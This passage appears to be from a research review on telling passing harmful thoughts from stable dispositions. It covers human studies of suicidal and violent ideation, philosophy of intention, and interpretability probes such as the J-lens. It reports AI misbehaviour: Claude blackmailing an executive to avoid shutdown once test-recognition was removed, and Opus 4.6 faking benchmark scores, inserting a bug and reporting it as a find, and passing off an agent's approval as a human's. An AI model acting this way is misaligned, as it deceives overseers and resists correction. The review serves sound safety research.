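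Frequency, duration and intensity did not predict attempts at either follow-up when the researchers considered all four features together. Feeling unable to control the thoughts predicted attempts in the first three weeks, but not later. The descriptions of frequency, duration and intensity given in hospital also correlated only weakly with those given at the follow-ups (0.20 to 0.33 for the same feature), so they may be poor measures of anything lasting.

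In *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues (2021) tracked how 83 patients' thoughts changed during a hospital stay by sending them four to six prompts a day, then recorded suicide attempts in the month after discharge. A model based on a questionnaire at admission predicted attempts with an AUROC of 0.71. A model based on the average strength of each patient's thoughts reached 0.81, and one based on how the thoughts varied reached 0.89. The most important predictors were sudden changes in the desire to die, the intention to die, and the ability to resist the urge.

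This finding could easily fail to replicate. Only nine patients made an attempt, while the best model used 72 measures of patients' thoughts. The researchers used methods that reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns, but these can't remove it with so few cases. The advantage of measuring change also disappeared when they added the share of prompts each patient had answered, with the models based on averages and on change both reaching 0.93.

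### Do persistent violent thoughts predict violence?

The closest evidence on harm to others comes from a study of American psychiatric patients, *Violent Thoughts and Violent Behavior Following Hospitalization for Mental Disorder* (Grisso, Davis and colleagues, 2000). The researchers asked patients in hospital whether they had thoughts of physically hurting other people, then recorded violence over the 20 weeks after discharge. About a third reported such thoughts.

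Violent thoughts were linked to later violence in some groups of patients but not in others. The link held for patients who kept reporting such thoughts after discharge, patients with severe symptoms, non-white patients, and patients with a substance abuse diagnosis but no major mental disorder.

The result suggests that a violent thought reported repeatedly is a better warning sign than one reported only in hospital. But it comes from comparing subgroups, which is more likely to produce chance findings than a single test planned in advance. The later reports of violent thoughts also came from the same period as the violence, so the violence may have caused the thoughts to persist. For example, a patient who had been in a fight might keep thinking about hurting the other person.

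### From intention to behaviour

Intending to do something goes further than thinking of it, but people fail to act on many of their intentions. Psychologists call this the *intention–behaviour gap*.

Correlations alone cannot show how much intentions affect behaviour, because people may intend to do what they already do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore pooled 47 experimental tests in which an intervention strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in the intervention groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of the controls, but scored higher than only about 64% of them on behaviour.

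So intentions probably affect behaviour, but by less than one might expect. Even 0.36 may overstate their effect, since an intervention that strengthens an intention can also teach people how to carry it out. Many of the experiments concerned health behaviours such as exercise, which people often fail to do even when they want to. The gap between intention and behaviour could be wider or narrower for harmful acts, which carry penalties and which most people have strong reasons to avoid.

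Intentions that stay the same over time seem to predict behaviour better than intentions that change. Sheeran and Abraham found this for exercise in *Mediator of Moderators* (2003). Conner and Norman reviewed later work in *Understanding the Intention-Behavior Gap* (2022) and reached a similar conclusion about strong intentions, which tend to be stable.

One reason stable intentions predict action better may be that earlier reports of them remain accurate. Suppose someone says in January that they intend to quit their job in June, then changes their mind in March. The January answer was accurate when they gave it, but it no longer describes their intention in June. Stability may therefore improve prediction without giving the intention any more influence on what the person does when the time comes to act.

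### Candidate markers

This research suggests five markers that might help to separate passing thoughts from dispositions to act.

| Marker | Question | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Has the person made a plan? | Moderate |
| Capability | Is the person able to go through with the act? | Moderate, but mostly measured after an attempt |
| Opportunity | Do circumstances allow the act? | Strong for whole populations, thin for individuals |
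| Persistence | Does the thought or intention last or return? | Mixed |
| Endorsement | Does the person want or intend to act? | Good for everyday intentions, weak for harm |

The ratings apply only to people. Most of the studies compare one person with another, while a developer usually wants to know how one model will behave in different situations. Two conversations with the same model use the same weights, so the model's underlying abilities cannot explain why it acts harmfully in only one of them, though the available tools might.

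Planning is the best-supported warning sign in individuals. In McHugh and colleagues' meta-analysis, suicide plans had an odds ratio of 8.5 for later suicide, compared with 3.2 for unspecified suicidal ideation. Only four studies measured plans, and some of them counted threats as plans. Rogers and colleagues cite a study of adolescents who had attempted suicide. Those who had seriously wanted to die and had spent over an hour planning were more than five times as likely to make another attempt over the next four to six years.

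The absence of a plan is much less reassuring. In Kessler and colleagues' survey, 4.6% of respondents had attempted suicide but only 3.9% had ever made a plan, so at least 15% of those who had attempted it had never made a plan. About 90% of unplanned first attempts came within a year of the first suicidal thoughts, compared with 60% of planned ones.

Klonsky, Qiu and Saffer conclude in *Recent advances in differentiating suicide attempters from suicide ideators* that people who have attempted suicide score higher on capability than people who have only thought of it. Bayliss and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies, are more cautious. Painful and provocative experiences seemed to contribute more than fearlessness about death, and an earlier review had found support for acquired capability in only half of the studies it covered. Most of the 90 studies measured everything at one time, and an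 attempt is itself painful and frightening, so a high score may be a result of the attempt rather than a cause.

Mars and colleagues found that adolescents who knew of self-harm by both a friend and a family member had 5.3 times the odds of having attempted suicide rather than only having thought about it. According to theories in this field, such exposure is a source of the capability to attempt suicide. But the study recorded exposure and attempts in the same year, and young people who harm themselves may be more likely to have friends who do.

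Opportunity is easier to study in populations than in individuals. Bayliss and colleagues found promising but sparse evidence on practical factors such as access to means. *Suicide Prevention Strategies Revisited* (Zalsman and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that restricting access to lethal means helps prevent suicide. This is better evidence of cause than most comparisons between people, because the restrictions change people's circumstances while presumably leaving their thoughts much the same. It also means that if someone has had no opportunity to act, the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about their disposition.

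Persistence is harder to judge, partly because the studies measured different things. Grisso and colleagues asked whether violent thoughts continued over weeks, while Rogers and colleagues asked how long a single episode of suicidal thinking lasted. A thought that returns every evening for months is persistent in the first sense even if each episode is brief. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that sharp changes may be a warning sign, so a monitor that detects only steady signals might miss some dangerous cases. The evidence for persistence is probably strongest for the stability of an intention, but it comes mainly from behaviours such as exercise.

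The experiments on intentions show that endorsement, in the sense of deciding to act, affects whether people act. They do not show that rejecting a thought prevents the act. In the Australian survey of aggressive thoughts, how strongly people rejected a thought was almost uncorrelated with their past aggression. Endorsement is also the marker that depends most on what people are willing to report, and someone who suddenly forms an intention may have had nothing to report when last asked.

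## What is a stable goal in a language model, and how could stability be measured?

Someone who intends to quit a job in June may spend most of May thinking about other things but still have the intention, and it will affect what they do in June. Philosophers call a mental state *occurrent* while it is active, and *standing* (or dispositional) if a person has it even when it is not active.

*Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely has this thought, but he holds the opinion all year. Similarly, "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as she would run one under some conditions.

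A model's activations reflect what it is computing at a given moment. A probe can therefore detect a lasting disposition only if something in the text triggers it or the model always keeps some trace of it active.

Philosophers disagree about what a standing state consists of. On the representational view, it is a stored representation that a person can retrieve when needed. On the dispositional view, it is a pattern in what the person does and would do, whatever produces that pattern. The encyclopedia describes a chess program whose many specific strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game, although nobody gave it a rule to do so. A language model might likewise tend to bring about a harmful outcome without representing that outcome anywhere, in which case a probe for the outcome would find nothing.

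Behaviour doesn't always reveal what someone believes. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it. People can also sincerely endorse a principle and often act against it. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes such cases as a gap between occurrent judgement and dispositional belief. So a single statement or probe reading is not enough to identify a standing state.

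### Intention as a commitment

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives an account of intention that is easier to test. Suppose he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He then has to work out how to get to the airport. His choice must fit his other plans, so he rules out the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then. He compares the cab and the bus, and when the time comes he normally makes the trip.

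In the meantime, he doesn't keep reconsidering whether to fly. Bratman considers this resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. It has limits, since someone who learns that an action has become impossible has to think again. But someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if they would have chosen a concert when deciding from scratch. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans.

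Bratman argues that people's intentions are stable because people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate. Those reasons may not apply to a language model, but his theory suggests things to look for in one. The table applies these things to the accounts assistant from earlier, which a developer suspects of aiming to divert money.

| Criterion | Test | Result that would support a goal |
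|---|---|---|
| It guides the choice of means | Block the usual way of moving money | The assistant finds another way |
| It rules out conflicting options | Offer a faster procedure that would expose the theft | The assistant avoids the procedure |
| It resists reconsideration | Interrupt with an unrelated task | The assistant returns to the plan |
| It responds to relevant changes | Make the theft impossible | The assistant stops trying |
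| It persists across contexts | Change the company, the user and the wording | The assistant pursues the same outcome |

The fourth test helps distinguish a goal from a habit. An assistant that keeps sending transfer requests from an empty account is probably acting out of habit. No single test is decisive, because an assistant might avoid a procedure for innocent reasons or return to a plan because its instructions require it.

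A model could also fail all of these tests and still do harm. Critics of Bratman point out that people perform spontaneous actions intentionally but without a plan (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). A model might similarly take a harmful action as soon as the chance arises and never pursue it again.

### Where could a goal persist?

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry information forward in three places.

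The first is the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. They normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. If a model pursues the same outcome in conversations that share no text, the tendency must come from the weights.

A goal can also persist in the text so far. The user may have stated it, or the model may have written "move the remainder on Friday" in its own notes. The model can use that line when generating any later token, and an agent that saves its notes to a file can read them in a new conversation. Deleting the line removes this source of persistence.

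Finally, the model can use activations from earlier tokens. At each layer, it computes two vectors for every token, a *key* and a *value*. For a later token, it also computes a *query* and compares it with the earlier keys. It then sums the earlier values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Information can therefore remain in an earlier token's values for thousands of tokens until a query matches the key. Until then, a probe that reads only the current token would miss it.

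The model computes earlier activations from the other two places, the text and the weights, so the same text produces the same keys and values apart from small numerical differences. But the activations can contain conclusions that the text never states. If the accounts assistant reads that an auditor is on leave, the activations at that point might represent an opportunity for theft even if no sentence mentions one.

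Developers can test separately whether a goal depends on the text of a conversation or on the model's weights. If removing one sentence from the conversation makes the goal disappear, it probably depended on that sentence, whereas a goal that returns in fresh conversations depends on the weights.

### The search for a persistent emotional state

A goal might also stay active at every token, which would make it much easier to monitor. The closest evidence comes from a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for this kind of persistent activity and did not find it.

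The emotion directions mostly tracked the current token, but earlier context had some lasting effect. In one test, a user described a marriage as going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In later layers, the "happy" direction's activation differed slightly between the two versions on the identical words, and differed more just before the assistant's reply. In another test, the text described two people with different emotions. Each person's emotion became active again when the text later mentioned that person, which suggests that the model retrieves emotions when they are relevant.

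Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to train a probe for an emotion that a character has throughout a conversation. They generated dialogues in which the character expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The probe had to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time.

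The probe did not work on ordinary documents, despite this apparent success. Scores were low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if a persistent state exists, the model either represents it in a way a linear probe cannot read or stores it in keys and values.

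This is a negative result about emotions in one model, and goals may work differently. Still, it means a monitor should not rely on a lasting goal producing a lasting signal. A brief signal can also be important, since steering with the "desperate" direction changed how often the model resorted to blackmail.

### Does the goal belong to a character?

Sofroniew and colleagues compare a language model to an author and the assistant to a character in its story. Models first learn to predict text by and about many kinds of people. Further training teaches them to answer as one character, which Anthropic calls Claude. On this view, a goal belongs to a character, and the model can portray characters with very different goals.

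The model reuses the same emotion directions for any pair of speakers, which fits this view but does not show whether the assistant has stable goals.

The role-play view helps explain how a model can represent a detailed harmful plan without having a lasting tendency to pursue it. When a model writes a thriller, the murderer's plan may guide the choice of means, rule out conflicting options and persist through a long digression. The plan could pass the first four tests in the table within the story, then fail the fifth as soon as the story ends.

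A goal that belongs to a character the model is playing can still cause harm. For example, if the character can use a payment system, it can move real money. And if training makes the model return to the same character in almost every conversation, that character's goals will be about as stable as the character. The practical questions are then how reliably the character returns and what might bring out a different one. These are harder to study because changing the role can also change a probe's output.

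### Decoding a map and a plan

If a model is pursuing a goal, its actions should make sense given how it represents the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid, between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares, showing the walls, its position and a goal square, and asked it to move one step at a time. They compared its moves with the best moves found by a search algorithm.

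Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which is evidence against a simple habit such as preferring to move right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in every run. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An apparent second goal may therefore be an association triggered by an object in the prompt.

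The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the map from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. In the 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the model and the goal were blurred, but on average less than two steps from the true ones.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of all moves were. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

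This is suggestive, but the true grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, with about 87% of moves optimal. Some mistakes would also fit the decoded map by chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a small error in the decoded position can make a bad move look optimal. The decoded map explained the largest share of mistakes, 88.4%, in grids with few walls.

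Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases. The rate for random guessing is about 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because routes often repeat the same move several times in a row. Reasoning made the next move easier to predict but lowered the map's accuracy from 75% to 60%, so the best time to read a model's representations may depend on what one wants to know.

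These experiments do not test for a stable goal, because the goal came from the prompt and the researchers did not check whether it would outlast the task. Their map probe located the goal square, which a model could represent accurately without trying to reach it. The evidence that the model was pursuing the goal is its moves and how well they fit the map. The link between the map and the moves is only a correlation, because replacing activations in a single layer at the tokens the probes read did not change the moves.

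### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model with a stable harmful goal might be expected to go wrong in the same way again and again. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether highly capable AI would behave so consistently, given how often people undermine their own aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, turned this idea into a measurement. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

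error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will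 look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal.

Harder questions take longer to answer, which could explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, but about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* replies that a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and be little evidence about the models.

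A more important objection, which RobertM raises in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, is that a model can have high error-incoherence and still coherently pursue goals that conflict with ours. A calculation with the squared-error version of the measure, which the study used for programming tasks, shows why. Suppose the accounts assistant should never steal but steals in one run out of ten. If a theft counts as 1 and no theft as 0, its average is 0.1 and the right answer is 0.

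bias² = 0.1² = 0.01

variance = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. For any yes-or-no harm, it equals the share of runs in which the model does not cause the harm. A rare harm therefore always appears highly incoherent, even if the model plans every theft carefully.

In a reply to RobertM's post, a member of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team member distinguished this from consistency within a single transcript, which the study did not measure. Within-transcript consistency may be more useful for detecting goals, because an assistant that steals in only one run out of ten might take several coordinated steps in that run. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

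### Separating a trait from an occasion

Repeating one task shows how consistently a model responds to it, but a stable goal also has to persist when the task changes. Psychologists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a high anxiety score reflects an anxious person or a bad day. They can use a state–trait model, which divides each score into three parts:

score = trait + occasion + error

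When a probe scores a model, the *trait* is what the model's scores have in common across contexts. The *occasion* is the effect of a particular context on that model's score, and the *error* is whatever changes when researchers repeat the measurement in the same context. Running the same text through the model twice would give the same score, so researchers have to make a minor change between runs, such as rewording the text.

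In an invented example, researchers apply a probe for harmful intent to many models in many contexts. They scale the scores so that the total variance is 1. Trait differences account for 0.2 of the variance, occasions for 0.6 and error for 0.2.

Two readings of the same model in the same context share both the trait variance (0.2) and the occasion variance (0.6), so the probe's reliability is 0.8. Readings of the same model in two different contexts share only the trait variance, so their correlation is 0.2. The probe gives repeatable scores, but most of what it measures depends on the context.

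Averaging over more contexts helps. With ten independent contexts, the trait variance stays at 0.2, while the variance from occasions and error falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The trait share is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71

Averaging ten readings from a single context would help much less. The error variance would fall to 0.02 but the occasion variance would stay at 0.6, so the trait share would be only 0.2/0.82, or about 0.24. The contexts also have to be independent, because ten similar fraud-prevention manuals might provide little more information than one.

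These variances are calculated across many models and do not describe any one of them. If every model had the same strong goal of causing harm, the trait variance would be zero, because the models would not differ. A large trait share means that differences between models persist across contexts, but not that any model is dangerous.

### Judging a single model

A developer often has only one model to judge, and has to look at how its scores vary between contexts. Suppose a probe gives two models these scores in the same six contexts:

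| Context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The means are the same, but the patterns are very different. Model B's steady scores look more like a trait, but they may only reflect the probe's baseline, since raising the constant *b* in the probe's formula by 1 would raise every score by 1 without changing the model. Model A's single high score might come from the text. If the sixth context is a transcript of a murder trial, almost any model might score high on it.

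To test these explanations, researchers need a *matched control* for each model, which is a second model with the same design, starting weights and training, except for whatever training might have produced the goal. They run each control on the same six contexts. If Model B's control also scores 1 every time, Model B's steady score is no evidence of a goal. If Model A's control also scores 6 in the last context, the text probably caused the spike. If it scores 0 there, the difference in training is the more likely cause.

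One control may not be enough, because training runs can differ by chance and further training can change what a probe's score means. Researchers who build model organisms can train several controls from the start. For a commercial model, the best available comparison may be an earlier version that differs in many other ways.

If the control scores 0 throughout, Model A may be more worrying than Model B, because a stable goal with a rare trigger could produce this pattern. The model organisms in *Telling FIBS* behaved similarly. Probes caught most of their false denials to paying enterprise users but almost none to free users.

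In such a case, averaging hides the high score. The sixth context's score of 6 becomes a mean of 1 across the six contexts, and adding 54 contexts that score 0 would lower the mean to 0.1. A better test is to repeat the sixth context with different names, amounts and wording to see whether the high score returns and which detail it depends on.

Researchers also have to find the trigger. If it occurs in 1% of contexts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a sample of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%. A sample of any size could miss the trigger if it is drawn from the wrong kinds of context.

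A high score that returns whenever the trigger appears would show only that the model responds consistently to the trigger. To show that the model has a stable goal, researchers would also have to block its first route to the outcome and see what it does.

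## Why do harmful concepts appear inside models that do not act on them?

A high score from a theft probe does not show what else the model was computing at that moment. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, can show other concepts too, because it converts an activation into a ranked list of words and does not require researchers to choose a concept in advance.

### How the J-lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the method. A small change to one token's activation at one layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors for that token and later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian describes these effects.

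The effects depend on the context. In a crime story, a certain change might make the model more likely to write "fraud", while in a recipe it might do nothing. The researchers therefore average the Jacobian over many positions in 1,000 prompts. For each layer ℓ,

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂(final vector at token *t*′) / ∂(activation at token *t*), for all *t*′ at or after *t*

To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by *J*_ℓ and convert the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

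Suppose moving an activation in some direction raises the score for "fraud" by 0.5 in one context, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. The average is 0.3, so "fraud" will tend to rank high whenever an activation lies far along that direction. If the effects were 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the average would be zero.

The J-lens works much like a set of linear probes, one for each token, because each token's score depends on a dot product. The probes' directions come from the model's own computation instead of labelled examples.

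The words on the list can reflect reasoning steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" became active inside it. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

### What the lens can miss

Most of what a model computes does not show up in the J-lens, whose active directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any one time. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Evidently it could use the fact that the passage was in Spanish without relying on the direction that the lens reads. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass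 these directions if training had made it automatic, so the absence of alarming words from the lens's list is only weak reassurance.

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one, so it shows up as "black". Its word lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly contain predictions of the next token. Even a readable list does not show how its words relate, so "threat" could refer to a threat the model faces or one it might make.

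*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of seven outside experts invited by Anthropic. Contributors from Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the moral status of AI systems, argue that the vocabulary gives a distorted picture of the representations. It may have several tokens for "dog" but none that distinguishes a dog that acts from one that is acted on. They also question whether the representations form a single connected system, since many unrelated ones could each influence future words.

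Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Replacing one word's direction with another's had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks mistakes in the replication or the use of a less capable model could explain the failures. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

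An experiment with an automated investigator shows how vague the J-lens's word lists can be. Researchers told a model that it would earn a reward for even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The investigator had to judge several claims about what the model had represented, including whether it had registered achieving a hidden goal. Using the J-lens, the investigator found words such as "reward" and "contestant", called the evidence inconclusive and scored 4.5 out of 10. Using a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences, the investigator scored 10. The comparison favours the second tool because the researchers had used its descriptions to help establish the correct answers.

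### The blackmail test

In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The scenario is meant to elicit blackmail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed him, but that Sonnet 4.5 never does.

The researchers applied the J-lens before the model had written anything. As the model read about the affair, the lens's list of words included "leverage", "black" and "scandal". At the shutdown notice, the list included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn to write, it included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". But "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared on the list early in the prompt.

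To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed 28 directions for tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They did this at every token, in the layers where the lens is most informative, and ran the model 30 times on each of six prompts.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
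| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If the runs were independent, the altered model's true rate of blackmail could plausibly be from 4% to 12%, and the unaltered model's could be as high as 2%. Because there were only six prompts, the uncertainty is probably larger.

### A passing thought or a disposition held back?

Words such as "leverage" would probably be active in any model that understood the emails, since the affair gives someone power over the executive. "Murder" names an act far more extreme than anything an email assistant was likely to attempt. These words may just be associations with the story.

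Readings taken before the model begins to write also cannot show which runs will end in blackmail and which in refusal. All runs on the same prompt start from the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, and diverge only when the model begins to write. At best, an earlier reading could indicate how likely blackmail is on that prompt.

The change in behaviour is better evidence of a disposition. With the test-related directions removed, the model treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it reasoned that blackmail was its only option. A disposition may appear only in rare conditions, which here may include the model not recognising a test. This is worrying because a model in ordinary use would usually have no test to recognise.

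Nanda objects that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing test-related words. A model that has just written "this is clearly a test" is likely to behave well afterwards, so preventing that sentence could change the outcome regardless of what the model had recognised beforehand. He still expects a real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even when it did not mention a test.

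A rough calculation supports him. About 52 of the 180 unaltered runs did not mention a test. If blackmail were as common in those runs as in the altered model's, at 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail would be about 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the runs that did not mention a test may have come mostly from certain prompts.

Removing the "fake" direction may also have made the model worse at doubting anything, including its own conclusion that it had no other choice. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would help show how much of the change comes from disrupting the model in general.

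The altered model also avoided blackmail in 167 of 180 runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising a test explains only part of its restraint. Most plausibly, the alarming words were largely a response to the emails, and the model also had a weak tendency towards blackmail, which recognising the test helped to hold back. The experiment does not show a stable goal, because all six prompts used much the same story and the researchers did not check whether the model would seek the same outcome by other means.

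### When the concept accompanies the act

Claude Opus 4.6 did cheat in a test before its release. Its task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. The concept "realistic" became active in the sentence where it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" became active as it typed the false values. The researchers think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

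Anyone reading the transcript could see the edit without the lens. The lens adds some evidence that the model represented the edit as deceptive and had not simply misunderstood the task, but this evidence is suggestive at best. Programmers use "manipulation" for ordinary changes to data, so it would help to know how often the word appears during honest edits. The researchers also chose this case as an illustration, and a few selected cases cannot show how often such words accompany deception.

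The same words can appear when a model detects deception and when it takes part in it:

| Model and situation | Words | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads the staged emails | "fake", "fictional" | Declined to blackmail |
| Opus 4.5 reads fabricated search results | "fake", "fraud", "poison" | Ignored the results |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug | "panic", "fake" | Decided to insert one and report it as a discovery |
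| Opus 4.6 has a second AI agent approve its action | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | Presented the approval as a human's |

A monitor triggered by "fake" would flag all four cases. In the third, the word stayed active while the model went back and forth between inventing a bug and trying again to find a real one, so its presence did not predict which the model would choose. Separating these cases requires knowing whose deception the word refers to, which the J-lens does not show.

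### Representing something in order to avoid it

A harmful concept may also be active because the model needs it to avoid the harm. *Verbalizable Representations* tests a harmless version of this idea. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip involving croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name either the country or a country the sentence did *not* describe.

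Claude could still name France after the "France" direction was removed from the earlier layers where the lens works. But when it was supposed to name another country, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Removing a different country's direction had a much smaller effect. Across 63 such sentences, the early representation of a concept seemed necessary for avoiding the concept but not for naming it.

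Removing the same direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. So a concept can help the model avoid a word at one layer and say it at another. If harmful concepts work the same way, a monitor that reads a single layer could flag part of a refusal as preparation to act. This remains a hypothesis, because avoiding a word is much simpler than refusing to take part in a crime.

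### Telling a model not to think of something

Developers often tell models to avoid certain subjects. In people, the evidence is mixed on whether suppressing a thought makes it more frequent. This question is often called the white bear problem, after an experiment in which participants tried not to think of a white bear.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated subject, such as citrus fruits, or ignoring it. They checked whether the subject reached the top of the J-lens list. It got there most often when they told Claude to think about the subject, less often when they told Claude to ignore it, and almost never when they did not mention it.

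Telling Claude that a subject was irrelevant made the subject much less active than simply mentioning it did. But an instruction such as "do not think about X" left the subject about as active as a mention. People have a similar difficulty when told not to think about something, though this result does not show that forbidding a thought makes it stronger than mentioning it would.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with probes on three open models. They took 136 descriptive tasks covering 17 concepts, including violence, fraud and self-harm, and gave the models five versions of each. For example, "Describe an arctic environment" appeared alone or with an instruction to include a white bear, to avoid mentioning one, to avoid mentioning or alluding to a large white arctic mammal, or to avoid mentioning flowers.

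Overall, probe scores were highest when the model had to include the concept, somewhat lower when it had to avoid the concept, and much lower when the prompt left the concept out. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidden concepts persist but do not consistently rebound above the level of an ordinary mention.

Some layers show slightly higher scores when a concept is suppressed than when it is requested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean score across all tokens at the first layer was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.76 when it requested the concept and 0.16 when it did not mention it. But the researchers reported this layer because the gap between forbidden and absent concepts was largest there, which makes a high score under suppression more likely. The average also includes the forbidden words in the prompt. When the researchers read only the last token, the effect of suppression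 peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while a requested concept stayed active in later layers.

When prompts told models not to mention a concept, none of the outputs contained the forbidden terms, compared with 48.3% when prompts requested the concept. The outputs were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care, which are related to the subject but do not suggest a harmful tendency.

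Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reach the opposite conclusion and report a rebound in most of the nine open models they tested. They used about 5,000 prompts that named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. Instead of reading activations, they measured the probability that the model would produce the forbidden word next:

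rebound = log₂(probability now) − average log₂(probability after the longest distractions)

If a word has a probability of 0.4% soon after the instruction and 0.1% after the longest distractions, the rebound is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Mann and colleagues found the largest rebounds when the distracting text was related to the topic, and the smallest when it repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or no rebound.

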